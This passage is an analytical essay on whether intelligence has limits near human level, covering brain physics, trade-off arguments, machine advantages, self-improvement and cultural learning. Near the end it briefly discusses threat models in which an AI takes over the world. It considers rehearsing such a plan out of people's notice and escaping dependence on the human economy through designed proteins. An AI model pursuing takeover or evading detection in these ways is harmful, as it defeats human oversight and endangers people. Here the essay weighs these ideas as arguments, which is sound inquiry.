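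Evolution could instead pack more neurons into the same space by making the fibres thinner, but thin fibres misfire. A nerve signal depends on ion channels, tiny valves in the cell's membrane that sometimes open at random because of heat. A few stray openings make no difference in a thick fibre, which has many channels, but a single one can set off a false signal in a very thin fibre. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped to calculate the effect, told Scientific American that fibres become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* gives a lower figure of 80 to 100 nanometres. On either figure, fibres could not get much thinner than the thinnest in the brain, which probably already misfire about six times a second. Slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second.

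Hofman concludes that a brain built like ours would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human volume. He estimates that modern humans have about two-thirds of that capacity.

### Could humans already be at the maximum?

Kelly asks on The Technium what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies far beyond humans. He argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so reason is probably finite too.

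Hofman's work gives him some support, since Hofman thinks human evolution has nearly reached the limits of *biological* intelligence. But even Hofman's figures leave some room above us, and they are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem. In Hofman's model, the maximum is the brain size at which the regions beneath the cortex have the most space. In larger brains, the cortex and its wiring start to crowd those regions out. The space left for them may be a sensible guide to how well a brain can coordinate its parts, but it is not a measure of intelligence.

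The model also assumes that the design stays the same, but design makes a large difference. When rodents evolve larger brains, their neurons get larger too, while most primate neurons stay small. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that humans fit 86 billion neurons into a 1.4-kilogram brain. A rodent with that many neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. Someone who had studied only rodents could have wrongly concluded from accurate data that no animal could have 86 billion neurons.

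Kelly is surely right that intelligence has some limit, but we cannot infer from this where the limit is. Speed has a limit too, and light travels about three million times faster than signals in the fastest human nerves. There is also reason to doubt that humans are near the limit of intelligence, because evolution favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, which need not be the greatest possible intelligence. Bostrom has argued that we are probably closer to the *least* intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because we started one soon after we became able to. This supports, but does not prove, Chalmers's judgement that the limit is unlikely to be exactly at the human level.

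### Hoel's trade-offs

Erik Hoel's argument, if it works, would apply to machines as well as brains. On The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine an organism that outdoes every other living thing in that thing's own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria in deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such a creature, he argues, because adapting to one environment makes an organism worse suited to others. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds, so that no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story and also factor huge numbers. He takes the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method does best on all possible problems, as one example of a broader principle.

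*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and Hoel, reports that Hoel also used savants as evidence. Savants have one extraordinary ability, often in memory, music or calculation, and many also have serious disabilities. Hoel compared mental abilities to sliders that are mostly linked so that raising one lowers others.

If that were the main reason people differ, people with good memories should tend to be worse at reasoning, and people with large vocabularies worse at mathematics. But as the blogger points out, mental abilities tend to go together. Psychologists call this pattern *g*, for "general intelligence", although *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* rightly warns that it shows only that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are good at everything.

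The correlation is still compatible with trade-offs. Every family has to divide its money between food and holidays, yet families that spend more on one usually spend more on the other, because some families are richer. Similarly, healthy brains with few harmful mutations could be better at everything, even if each brain has to divide its resources among different abilities. But the correlation does show that, among people, differences in total resources matter more than differences in how brains divide them. This is a serious problem for Hoel, because engineers can increase a machine's total resources by giving it more chips and electricity.

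Savants are also weak evidence. A savant's disability may have the same cause as the talent without being necessary for it, and an unusual talent attracts more attention when it comes with a disability. The blogger adds that some savants have no obvious deficits, which is hard to explain if great ability in one area requires a deficit in another. Savants' feats may also be less extreme than they seem. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who paints whole cities after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or only 4 bits per second, and he actually gets some of the details wrong.

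Hoel's comparison with organisms is also weak because a program can add abilities when it needs them. An orca cannot grow wings in order to fly, but a program can run a chess engine to play chess and a calculator to multiply. It also doesn't have to be perfect at any task to be better than people at many, just as people are better than lizards at a huge range of tasks without being perfect at any. In a note he later added to his essay, Hoel concedes that individual AI systems can now do many different tasks well and says he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he needs a further reason why a principle that permits human-level generality would rule out anything beyond it.

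### The growth of the human brain

Yudkowsky argues from the history of the brain that intelligence does not run into steeply diminishing returns. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefits of a little more tissue outweigh the drawbacks. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for over two million years. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of extra tissue was rising, probably because the brain was becoming better organised internally and could make better use of each addition. He does not claim that a brain three times as large is three times as intelligent.

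The inference has a gap, because brains will also grow if their benefits stay the same but they become easier to sustain. Herculano-Houzel thinks this happened when people learned to cook, which lets them get far more calories from the same food. She estimates that our ancestors went from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion around the time they began using fire, and later to 86 billion. Econlib (2005) describes a different explanation by the economist Arthur Robson. A large brain takes years to grow and train, so an animal that will probably die young gains too little from one to justify the effort. Once our ancestors began living longer, they had more years to benefit from the same brain. On either account, brains could have tripled in size even if each addition was less useful than the one before.

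Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, which is not quite the benefit at issue here. A slightly cleverer person may have more descendants by outwitting the neighbours. But if the neighbours evolve to be cleverer too, everyone ends up with a brain that needs more energy, and nobody gains much of an advantage. Hofman says it is far from clear how much diet, climate, social life and other pressures each contributed. So the fossil record is compatible with rising returns, but it does not establish them.

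### What a computer escapes

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones, all of which increase as computers improve. The table lists them beside the human limits.

| | A person | A digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Reads at about 28 to 45 bits per second | Can take in several books in seconds |
| Thinking speed | Follows one line of thought at a time | Can run faster, or explore many lines at once, with more computing power |
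| Memory | Holds about seven digits in mind | Can hold far more at once and memorise large parts of the internet |
| Hardware | Keeps the same brain for life | Can move to a faster or more efficient computer |
| Copying | Needs about twenty years to raise and educate a successor | Can copy itself along with everything it has learned, and restore a backup |
| Sharing experience | Has to explain it to others | Can share full records and, between similar copies, the changes that learning made |

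Notebooks, calculators and search engines do a great deal to make up for a poor memory, but a person still has to read the results at a few dozen bits per second and fit them into the same small working memory. Nobody can keep a whole library in mind and notice when a remark in one book contradicts a table in another.

Several of the brain's problems also affect computers, but at a very different scale. Wires take up space on chips, and the smallest transistors suffer from random errors much as thin nerve fibres do. Signals also need time to cross a data centre, but light in glass fibre covers 300 metres in about 1.5 microseconds, hundreds of times less than the fastest nerve fibres take to cross the cortex. If one type of chip reaches its limits, engineers can start again with another, whereas evolution has to modify existing animals.

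The brain's greatest physical advantage over machines is its energy efficiency. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as about 67 million human brains. A machine that needed that much power to match a few thousand experts would be a remarkable achievement but a very expensive way to do the work. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue hardware, which works with continuous quantities as brains partly do, could in principle use less energy. They expect the cost of a given amount of AI work to keep falling, although more capable systems may need much more computing power. The expense could therefore slow the spread of superintelligence or restrict who can afford it. It does not limit intelligence to the human level, because a data centre can draw far more power than an animal can get from food.

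Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possibility they credit to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. Because people can take in and pass on so little information, they have to compress what they know into simple, general ideas. A machine that can take in far more may never need to do this, and may not learn to do it as well. If Lawrence is right, this limit is part of the reason the human brain works so well. Systems trained on human writing do seem to pick up many human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

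Other limits apply however good the hardware is. No signal can travel faster than light, some problems would take impossibly long to compute, and some facts cannot be learned without measurements that nobody has made. None of these limits is known to be close to human ability.

### Operating on one's own brain

Cegłowski's remark about operating on his own brain was part of an argument against the intelligence explosion. An explosion, he said, requires the AI to have some feature it can keep improving to get better at improving itself. Brains are too interconnected for anyone to find and upgrade such a part, and he thought AI systems might well be the same.

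He was right that AI systems are heavily interconnected, but the reply to Chiang applies here too. Engineers can try many versions and keep the best without finding the part responsible, much as evolution improved brains without understanding them. Even rare, small gains can add up. If only one change in a thousand improves a program, and only by 1 percent, 100,000 trials would yield about a hundred improvements. Together they would make the program about 2.7 times as good, provided that the gains compound and new ones keep turning up.

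Something like this already happens. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small changes. AI systems have also found better circuits for computer chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, the calculation that takes up most of a neural network's time. In both cases an AI improved something that AI systems run on, without anyone first locating the part of the AI that was good at research.

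But trial and error works only if there is a good test for improvement. A program can check within minutes whether a new method of multiplying is faster. It might need long experiments to find out whether a change has improved its scientific judgement. A change that helps with one task may also harm another unnoticed, as Cegłowski's point about interconnection suggests. Retraining a large model for every trial would be very expensive, and the easy improvements may run out. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could accelerate dramatically, fade quickly or do anything in between, and they know of no historical precedent from which to forecast it.

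## People without access to others' knowledge, and experiments on social learning

A person with a healthy brain achieves very little with nobody to learn from. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate the planet because they copy each other well enough to sustain cumulative culture, and that one person's unaided cleverness counts for much less than most of us suppose. Anthropologists call this view the cultural niche hypothesis. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a population with "relatively weak individual intelligence" can produce things that no single genius could have invented, by inventing and selecting ideas over many generations.

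Some critics of superintelligence argue that if upbringing and teaching make a mind, engineers who built a very powerful artificial brain would have only the equivalent of a newborn. Chollet cites feral children, who grow up outside human society, as evidence. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he says that they become "effectively animals" and can no longer learn language. Cegłowski calls his version the argument from childhood. He says in Idle Words that even the smartest people are born helpless and crying, and need years among other people to become intelligent. He suggests that an AI would need decades of babysitting too.

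These arguments combine two different needs. Children need company and conversation for their mental abilities to develop normally, while adults with normal abilities still need to learn from somebody which plants are poisonous. A machine might have one of these needs without the other.

### Children who grew up in isolation

In January 1800, villagers in the Aveyron district of southern France caught a boy of about twelve who had been living wild and could not speak. Jean Itard, a young doctor in Paris, named him Victor and taught him for about five years. Victor learned to understand a fair number of words and to ask for milk by arranging letters, but he never really learned to talk. Philippe Pinel, a leading French psychiatrist, had examined him and thought he had an incurable mental disability. Nobody can now establish whether Pinel was right, but if he was, Victor's parents may have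 abandoned him because he was not developing normally, and his isolation explains much less of his failure to learn to talk.

Genie, as researchers called her, was thirteen when authorities in Los Angeles County found her in 1970. Her father had kept her shut in a bedroom since she was a toddler, usually tied to a chair, and had beaten her for making noise. With help she learned many words but very little grammar. A doctor had suspected a disability before her confinement began. Susan Curtiss, the linguist who studied her most closely, did not think she had one, and Genie did well on some tests of visual pattern recognition. But besides being isolated, she had been underfed and terrified for more than ten years, which could damage a child even if people had taught her.

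In the 1940s the sociologist Kingsley Davis described Isabelle, an American girl who spent her first six and a half years shut away with her mother, who was deaf and did not speak. At first Isabelle could only croak, and she did very badly on tests. After about two years of intensive teaching, she was close to normal for her age. Chollet's claim that such children can no longer learn language is therefore too strong, at least for a child who has had one person's company and gets help early enough.

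Single cases like these cannot separate the effects of missing conversation from those of missing food and affection. A randomised experiment in Romania gives better evidence. In 2007 Charles Nelson and colleagues reported on 136 young children from institutions in Bucharest, half of whom they had randomly assigned to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those not assigned to foster care and 109 for local children raised by their own families. Foster care clearly helped, but a foster family gives a child attention and affection as well as information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from what the children were taught.

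### A new language in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s, Nicaragua had no sign language, and most deaf people there had little contact with each other. They communicated with their families through home-made gestures. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children began to share their gestures in the playground and on the buses. Younger children learned these from the older ones and turned them into a full language.

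Linguists could compare people who had joined at different stages. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked thirty deaf signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a hill. Signers from the earliest group mostly showed the rolling and the downward movement in a single gesture, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they speak. Those who had joined later as young children tended to use one sign for rolling and another for going down, though nobody had taught them to. Separate signs are closer to the way other languages work, and people can reuse them in new combinations.

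The deaf schoolchildren in Managua ended up with a grammar that was not there for them to copy, so their brains must have contributed a great deal. This counts against the view that intelligence comes entirely from culture. But a brain alone does not seem to be enough either. Deaf people who grew up among hearing relatives, with no other deaf people around them, had equally good brains and never developed a full language. Even in Managua, it took more than one generation of schoolchildren to develop one.

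The language also seems to have affected how people thought. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported that older signers, who had few signs for knowing and believing, were worse than younger ones at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better. They were adults by then, so it had not been too late for them to learn.

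### Toddlers and apes

If people's advantage over apes comes mainly from learning from each other, young children should resemble apes in most ways but be much better at social learning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under one of several cups or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as copying how someone opened a tube or understanding where a person was pointing.

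On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent correct, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74 percent, roughly twice the score of either ape species. The comparison is not entirely fair, because all the testers were human and the children had grown up among people who constantly pointed things out to them. Children of that age also reason much less well than adults, so the result doesn't show that adults and chimpanzees understand physics equally well.

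*Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes much further and claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". It attributes nearly all of the visible difference to an inborn drive to imitate. Even if this were right, it would not help the critics much, because an exceptional ability to learn from others is still a feature of individual brains. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learn far less than human children do. If a modest change to the brain allowed one species of ape to build a civilisation, a machine much better than humans at learning from others might gain a great deal.

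### A brain that always had teachers

In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of a newborn kitten shut for its first few months. When they opened it, the eye was healthy, but the cat could hardly see with it, because its brain had not developed normal connections to that eye. Yudkowsky uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, to explain feral children. Evolution tends to produce genes that rely on whatever is always present. Animals with eyes have nearly always grown up in the light, so being able to develop sight without it gave no advantage. Human children have likewise nearly always grown up among people, so it isn't surprising that their brains depend on this.

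In the MIRI reply, he imagines that one child in ten had always grown up in the dark. The species would probably have evolved some substitute for light, such as a retina that sends the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on. Something similar happens in real mammals. Waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and help to organise the brain's visual connections. Designers can also build things that evolution never reached, such as skyscrapers with steel frames. So the damage done to an isolated child shows that human brains need company, but not that every possible mind would.

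I think this answers the argument from feral children, but not everything that critics say about culture. Light lets the visual system develop in much the same way in everyone, while teaching also supplies particular facts and techniques that healthy development alone would not produce. *Limits to Learning* gives the example of numerals. Romans had normal brains and childhoods, yet Europeans kept using Roman numerals for over a thousand years and got a better system only when scholars translated Arabic texts. If a mind needs this kind of help, it needs information that somebody had to discover, and redesigning its brain would not supply that.

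### Explorers and poisonous food

Lost explorers show how badly adults can do without local knowledge. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne to cross Australia. They got close to the north coast, but when they and a companion, John King, returned to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, the men guarding it had left that same day. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather nardoo and ate large amounts of it, but they grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died within about three months. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

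Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that probably removed much of the danger, but the explorers seem to have left out some of the steps. Vitamin deficiency may not have been the only cause of death, since the explorers were already exhausted and short of other food. Still, the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain and were living in the same place, and much of the difference in how the two groups fared was due to knowledge.

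Wills could not have learned about vitamin B1 by thinking harder, since nobody identified it until the twentieth century. But he could have done without the chemistry by watching the Yandruwandha more closely and copying everything they did, or by staying with them as King did. Burke had made this harder by firing a gun to drive some of them away. *Limits to Learning* makes a similar point about Arctic explorers who starved because they did not know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. These stories are good evidence that a clever stranger can die for lack of local knowledge, but weaker evidence about a machine that starts out with the written records of many societies, as today's language models do.

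Some knowledge is harder to get by watching for results. Bitter manioc, a root that millions of people eat, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* reports Henrich's observation that long soaking and toasting make it edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over time. A cook who skipped a step to save work might notice nothing wrong for years, so tradition protects people better than their own judgement would. But a chemist with a simple test can measure the cyanide the same day. People are limited here partly by their senses, and instruments can make up for that.

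### Tasmania's missing tools

Tasmania may be a case of a whole society losing skills after it lost contact with its neighbours. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the islanders had probably lost skills, including how to make bone tools, warm clothing and fishing gear, because there were no longer enough people to keep them going. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from soon after that.

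In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the next one to copy. A larger population is more likely to produce somebody better. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β measures how much the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. When the result is negative, the skill slowly decays. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

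N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For example, if α is seven times β, it takes about 620 learners to maintain a skill. If α is half that, it takes only 19, and if α is zero, a single learner is enough. In this model, then, people need large societies because they copy badly. A machine that copies exactly would not need hundreds of others just to avoid forgetting how to make a fish hook, but it would still need a source of new variations to improve.

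The archaeology is less clear than the mathematics. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues say in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefacts we can be sure the Tasmanians stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Henrich acknowledges that the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, so even the loss of fishing is uncertain.

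Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared the effects of population size and other factors, such as environmental risk, on technology. Six found no effect of population size. But Collard, one of these critics, had earlier found with Ruttle and other colleagues that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013).

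Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the relevant population size is the number of people who share information. A census can miss this, because neighbouring groups often learn from each other. They also rejected the complaint that Henrich's model works only if everybody copies the best person. If people mostly learn from their parents and only sometimes copy someone more skilled, skills change more slowly, but the smallest population that can keep them stays the same. Vaesen's own earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), had found that the model largely survived changes to its assumptions. But Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

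Henrich and colleagues say that little in their theory depends on Tasmania. Critics of superintelligence would be wise not to depend on it either.

### Experiments with groups

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide who learns from whom. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then had fifteen tries at drawing one in a computer game. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* (2013) reports that the larger groups developed more effective designs.

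Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found something similar with puzzles. Each generation got further than the last when people could look at three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when they could look at only one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from an experiment with paper planes. Planes flew further over successive generations when each person could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. People who practised alone improved about as much as those who learned from one plane-maker. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing too many planes overloaded people's working memory, so they copied less selectively. If this is right, larger groups failed to help because of a human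 limit that a machine might not have.

How people learn from each other matters, as well as how many of them there are. Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, describe an experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues in which people learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone, then passed the skill on to the next person. Some learners saw only the finished flakes, some watched a person at work, and others had a teacher who could gesture, talk or adjust their grip. Learners with a teacher produced more good flakes, and produced them faster, than those who only watched. Talking helped more than gesturing.

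These results are hard to apply to superintelligence because the experimenters matched the tasks to human ability. Derex and Brand advise researchers to choose a task that people cannot solve in a few tries but that is easy enough for a group to make progress on during the experiment, since otherwise there would be nothing to measure. A much more capable learner might solve the same task immediately and alone, in which case the group would add nothing.

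*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a recent modelling study, suggests this could be a general pattern. In its simulations, social learning was reliable only among agents of middling ability, because very limited agents did not behave well enough to be worth copying and very capable ones hardly needed to copy. The study suggests that humans can still be an exception, because they keep changing their own environment. What counts as capable also depends on how hard the problem is, so a machine might not need help with paper planes but still need it with cancer.

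### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Another experiment tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel rolls faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass starts higher up.

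In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues arranged the students in chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see the results of the previous student's last two. To measure understanding, the researchers asked the students to predict which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the students' understanding did not improve. In some chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited one explored fewer possibilities.

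In a 2021 partial replication by François Osiurak and colleagues, however, students' understanding did improve as the wheel got faster. The same year, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported from fieldwork in Tanzania that Hadza hunters understood some, but not all, of the mechanics of their bows. So people can improve things without fully understanding them, but it is less clear how often they do so with no understanding at all.

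The wheel is also an easy case for trial and error, because small changes give quick, measurable results. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes between making better use of effects that people already exploit and finding new ones, and thinks that the most important features of human culture come from finding new ones. Moving weights on a wheel only makes better use of a known effect, so it need not lead to an invention like the electric motor, which uses a different effect.

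I think the original result suggests that intelligence matters a lot for progress, though critics might draw the opposite conclusion. If people improve their tools while hardly understanding them, they probably overlook many improvements that a better understanding would reveal. A student who knew both principles could have skipped most of the bad arrangements. Human culture may be powerful because it makes up for weak individual reasoning, and if so, we can infer little from its success about what strong reasoning could do.

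### How much people think they understand

People are often surprised to learn how much they depend on what others know. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They began with 16 graduate students at Yale and later tested larger and more varied groups. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a specific question, such as how to pick a lock.

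Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, so it was not just general overconfidence. People seem to mistake being able to use or look at a device for knowing how it works. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found a similar drop when they asked Americans to explain political policies.

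This supports the critics' claim that much of the knowledge we think we have is really in other people's heads. It may also explain why people so easily imagine a lone genius or machine working everything out from scratch. *Limits to Learning* warns that people who have learned something easily are tempted to think they could have invented it in five minutes. But the illusion doesn't limit how much a mind can understand. A machine could store detailed explanations of every common device, and many of these already exist in manuals that few people read.

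### Would a machine need a long childhood?

Cegłowski gives three reasons to expect an AI to grow up slowly. Events in the real world take seconds or longer, however fast the observer thinks. The first AI would have only humans to interact with, and they are slow. He also says that more intelligent animal species take longer to grow up.

The evidence from animals is the weakest of these. Clever mammals tend to have long childhoods, but they also tend to have large brains that take years to grow. Octopuses solve difficult problems, get no help from their parents, and usually live only a year or two. Even among mammals, the length of childhood may depend more on how slowly the young can grow and take in information than on how much time intelligence requires.

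Rough arithmetic suggests that slow intake matters. At the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for deliberate human thought, a person who is awake for sixteen hours a day takes in about 4.2 billion bits in twenty years, or around half a gigabyte. A computer can read that in seconds. The figure leaves out what the brain handles unconsciously, some of which surely matters for learning to see, move and judge people. But it shows that a childhood's worth of deliberate lessons need not take twenty years.

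Human slowness also limits each conversation more than it limits the total amount of conversation. If copies of a system talked to a million people for one hour each and pooled what they learned, they would have about 114 years of conversation in an hour. They could not learn everything this way, because some lessons make sense only after earlier ones, and a friendship that takes ten years to develop cannot be split into thousands of short ones. Cegłowski reasonably says that an AI might develop faster than a child, but that it is unclear how much faster. This doesn't support his figure of decades.

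Yudkowsky's more general reply is that a learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot. It is a mathematical fact that a learner with no information about a problem needs some to solve it, but it doesn't follow that the learning must take three decades instead of three days. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human experience at Go after only three days of playing against itself.

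### Data as a limit on every learner

*Limits to Learning* has the best answer to this. AlphaGo Zero could learn so fast because every game against itself gave it new, perfectly accurate data about Go. People invented the rules, so a computer can simulate the game exactly. Nobody can simulate the whole world that way, so any mind that wants to learn about medicine or politics has to collect data from the world, which takes time however intelligent it is. The post says it would take a "miracle" of pure reason for a machine to know things without observing them.

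Statistics supports part of this. Suppose a coin lands heads either 73 or 75 percent of the time, and the only evidence is the results of flips. Determining which is true with reasonable confidence takes thousands of flips. A genius needs about as many as a competent statistics student, because the information is not there until somebody flips the coin. This kind of limit applies to minds in general, unlike the limits of skull size or working memory.

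But how much data a problem requires also depends on how cleverly the learner collects it. Suppose that one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and that a test can detect it even in a mixture of many samples. Testing the samples one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing half of them together, testing the mixture, and repeatedly halving whichever group contains the virus takes only about ten, or one-fiftieth as many. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

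Data limits what any learner can do, but that doesn't place the limit near human performance. Critics would also need to show that people already get most of what they can from the data they have, and the history of science makes this doubtful. People had watched the planets for thousands of years before Kepler worked out that their orbits are ellipses, and he did it with observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. But Brahe's measurements were unusually accurate, and no amount of thought would have replaced them.

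The post also includes a hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. Most people would probably take the papers. The papers would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their measurements, so this preference doesn't show that data is worth more than intelligence.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes a more ambitious version of the cultural argument. It argues that even a single general intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions and ways of passing knowledge on. Bakshi accepts that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence we can study, and so tries to keep only the conditions that *any* such intelligence would need. This is the right aim, but Turing's warning about induction applies, so we need an explanation of why a mind without these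 conditions would fail. We have a good explanation of why a mind would need data, but the best explanations we have of why it would need teachers, parents and a large population depend on human brains being slow to learn and bad at copying.

*Limits to Learning* argues that a machine that tried something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would lack the necessary experience, so it would have to try, fail and be noticed before it could succeed. This is plausible for a plan that depends on how millions of people will react. But people have sometimes succeeded at unprecedented things on the first full attempt. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon the first time anyone tried to land people there. As the post points out, the astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and engineers had been failing at rockets for years. They got the experience they needed from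 rehearsals and from testing the parts separately. A machine could do the same, and people would be more likely to notice if it had to do more of the rehearsal in public.

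## Societies, companies and crowds compared with a single mind

About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and none of them could have reached the Moon alone. Some critics conclude that intelligence belongs mainly to societies, so a superintelligent machine would be one more clever individual who could do little without everybody else. This is a stronger claim than saying that a mind needs teachers or data, because it implies that even a fully educated machine would fall far short of a civilisation.

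### The Professor and the boat

In Idle Words, Cegłowski says that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is spread across a whole civilisation. He calls his version the argument from Gilligan's Island, after a 1960s American television comedy about seven castaways. One of them, the Professor, is brilliant and makes a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat.

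The Professor fails mainly because his success would have ended the series. Real castaways have escaped. In 1609 the English ship *Sea Venture* ran onto a reef off Bermuda with about 150 people aboard, and within ten months they had built two new ships and sailed them to Virginia. They had carpenters, cedar trees and fittings from the wreck, so their escape supports Cegłowski's view that skills, tools and labour matter more than one person's brilliance.

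An AI that had learned from humanity's writings would have knowledge that a castaway lacks, but it would still need people's labour and factories. If people ran the power stations and chip plants it relied on, they could refuse to supply it. This is a serious point about how much power an AI could gain, but it doesn't show that the AI would be less intelligent than the people it depended on, since a brilliant surgeon also depends on the people who supply the hospital's electricity.

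Yudkowsky suggests in the MIRI reply that an agent's dependence on the human economy might not last. An agent that could design proteins to do whatever it wanted could build its own biological machinery and stop needing most of what the economy produces. This is a conjecture, and the agent would at first need someone else's laboratory.

### Designing a greater mind

Chollet applies the same idea to the design of AI. He writes that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, with the help of books, computers and centuries of accumulated science. No individual could do it, and he infers that a superhuman AI could not build an AI greater than itself either. He accepts that superhuman AI may come and denies only that it would set off an intelligence explosion.

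Yudkowsky replies that this inference needs a very general premise, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. The chess computer Deep Blue refuted that premise when it beat the world champion in 1997, and AlphaGo Zero refuted it again. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI would be an exception.

One possible answer is that a chess program needs nothing from outside once it is running, while an AI designer needs chips, electricity and time on large computers to test ideas. This is a good reason to think that even a brilliant machine would need an economy behind it. But human researchers need one too, and some get much better results than others from the same equipment. Chollet would have to explain why a machine could do no better than a person given the same laboratory resources.

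### Companies as superintelligences

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues that corporations already have far more than human intelligence and are already working to improve themselves. His favourite example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop has helped to make chips enormously more powerful, but the time they take to double in power has stayed roughly constant. In an earlier essay, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam says that companies like Intel and Google tend to grow more slowly as they get larger.

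Intel is not a superintelligence under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, which requires outperforming organisations like Intel. Naam can accept this, because he needs only the weaker claim that something smarter than any one person has been improving itself for decades without an intelligence explosion.

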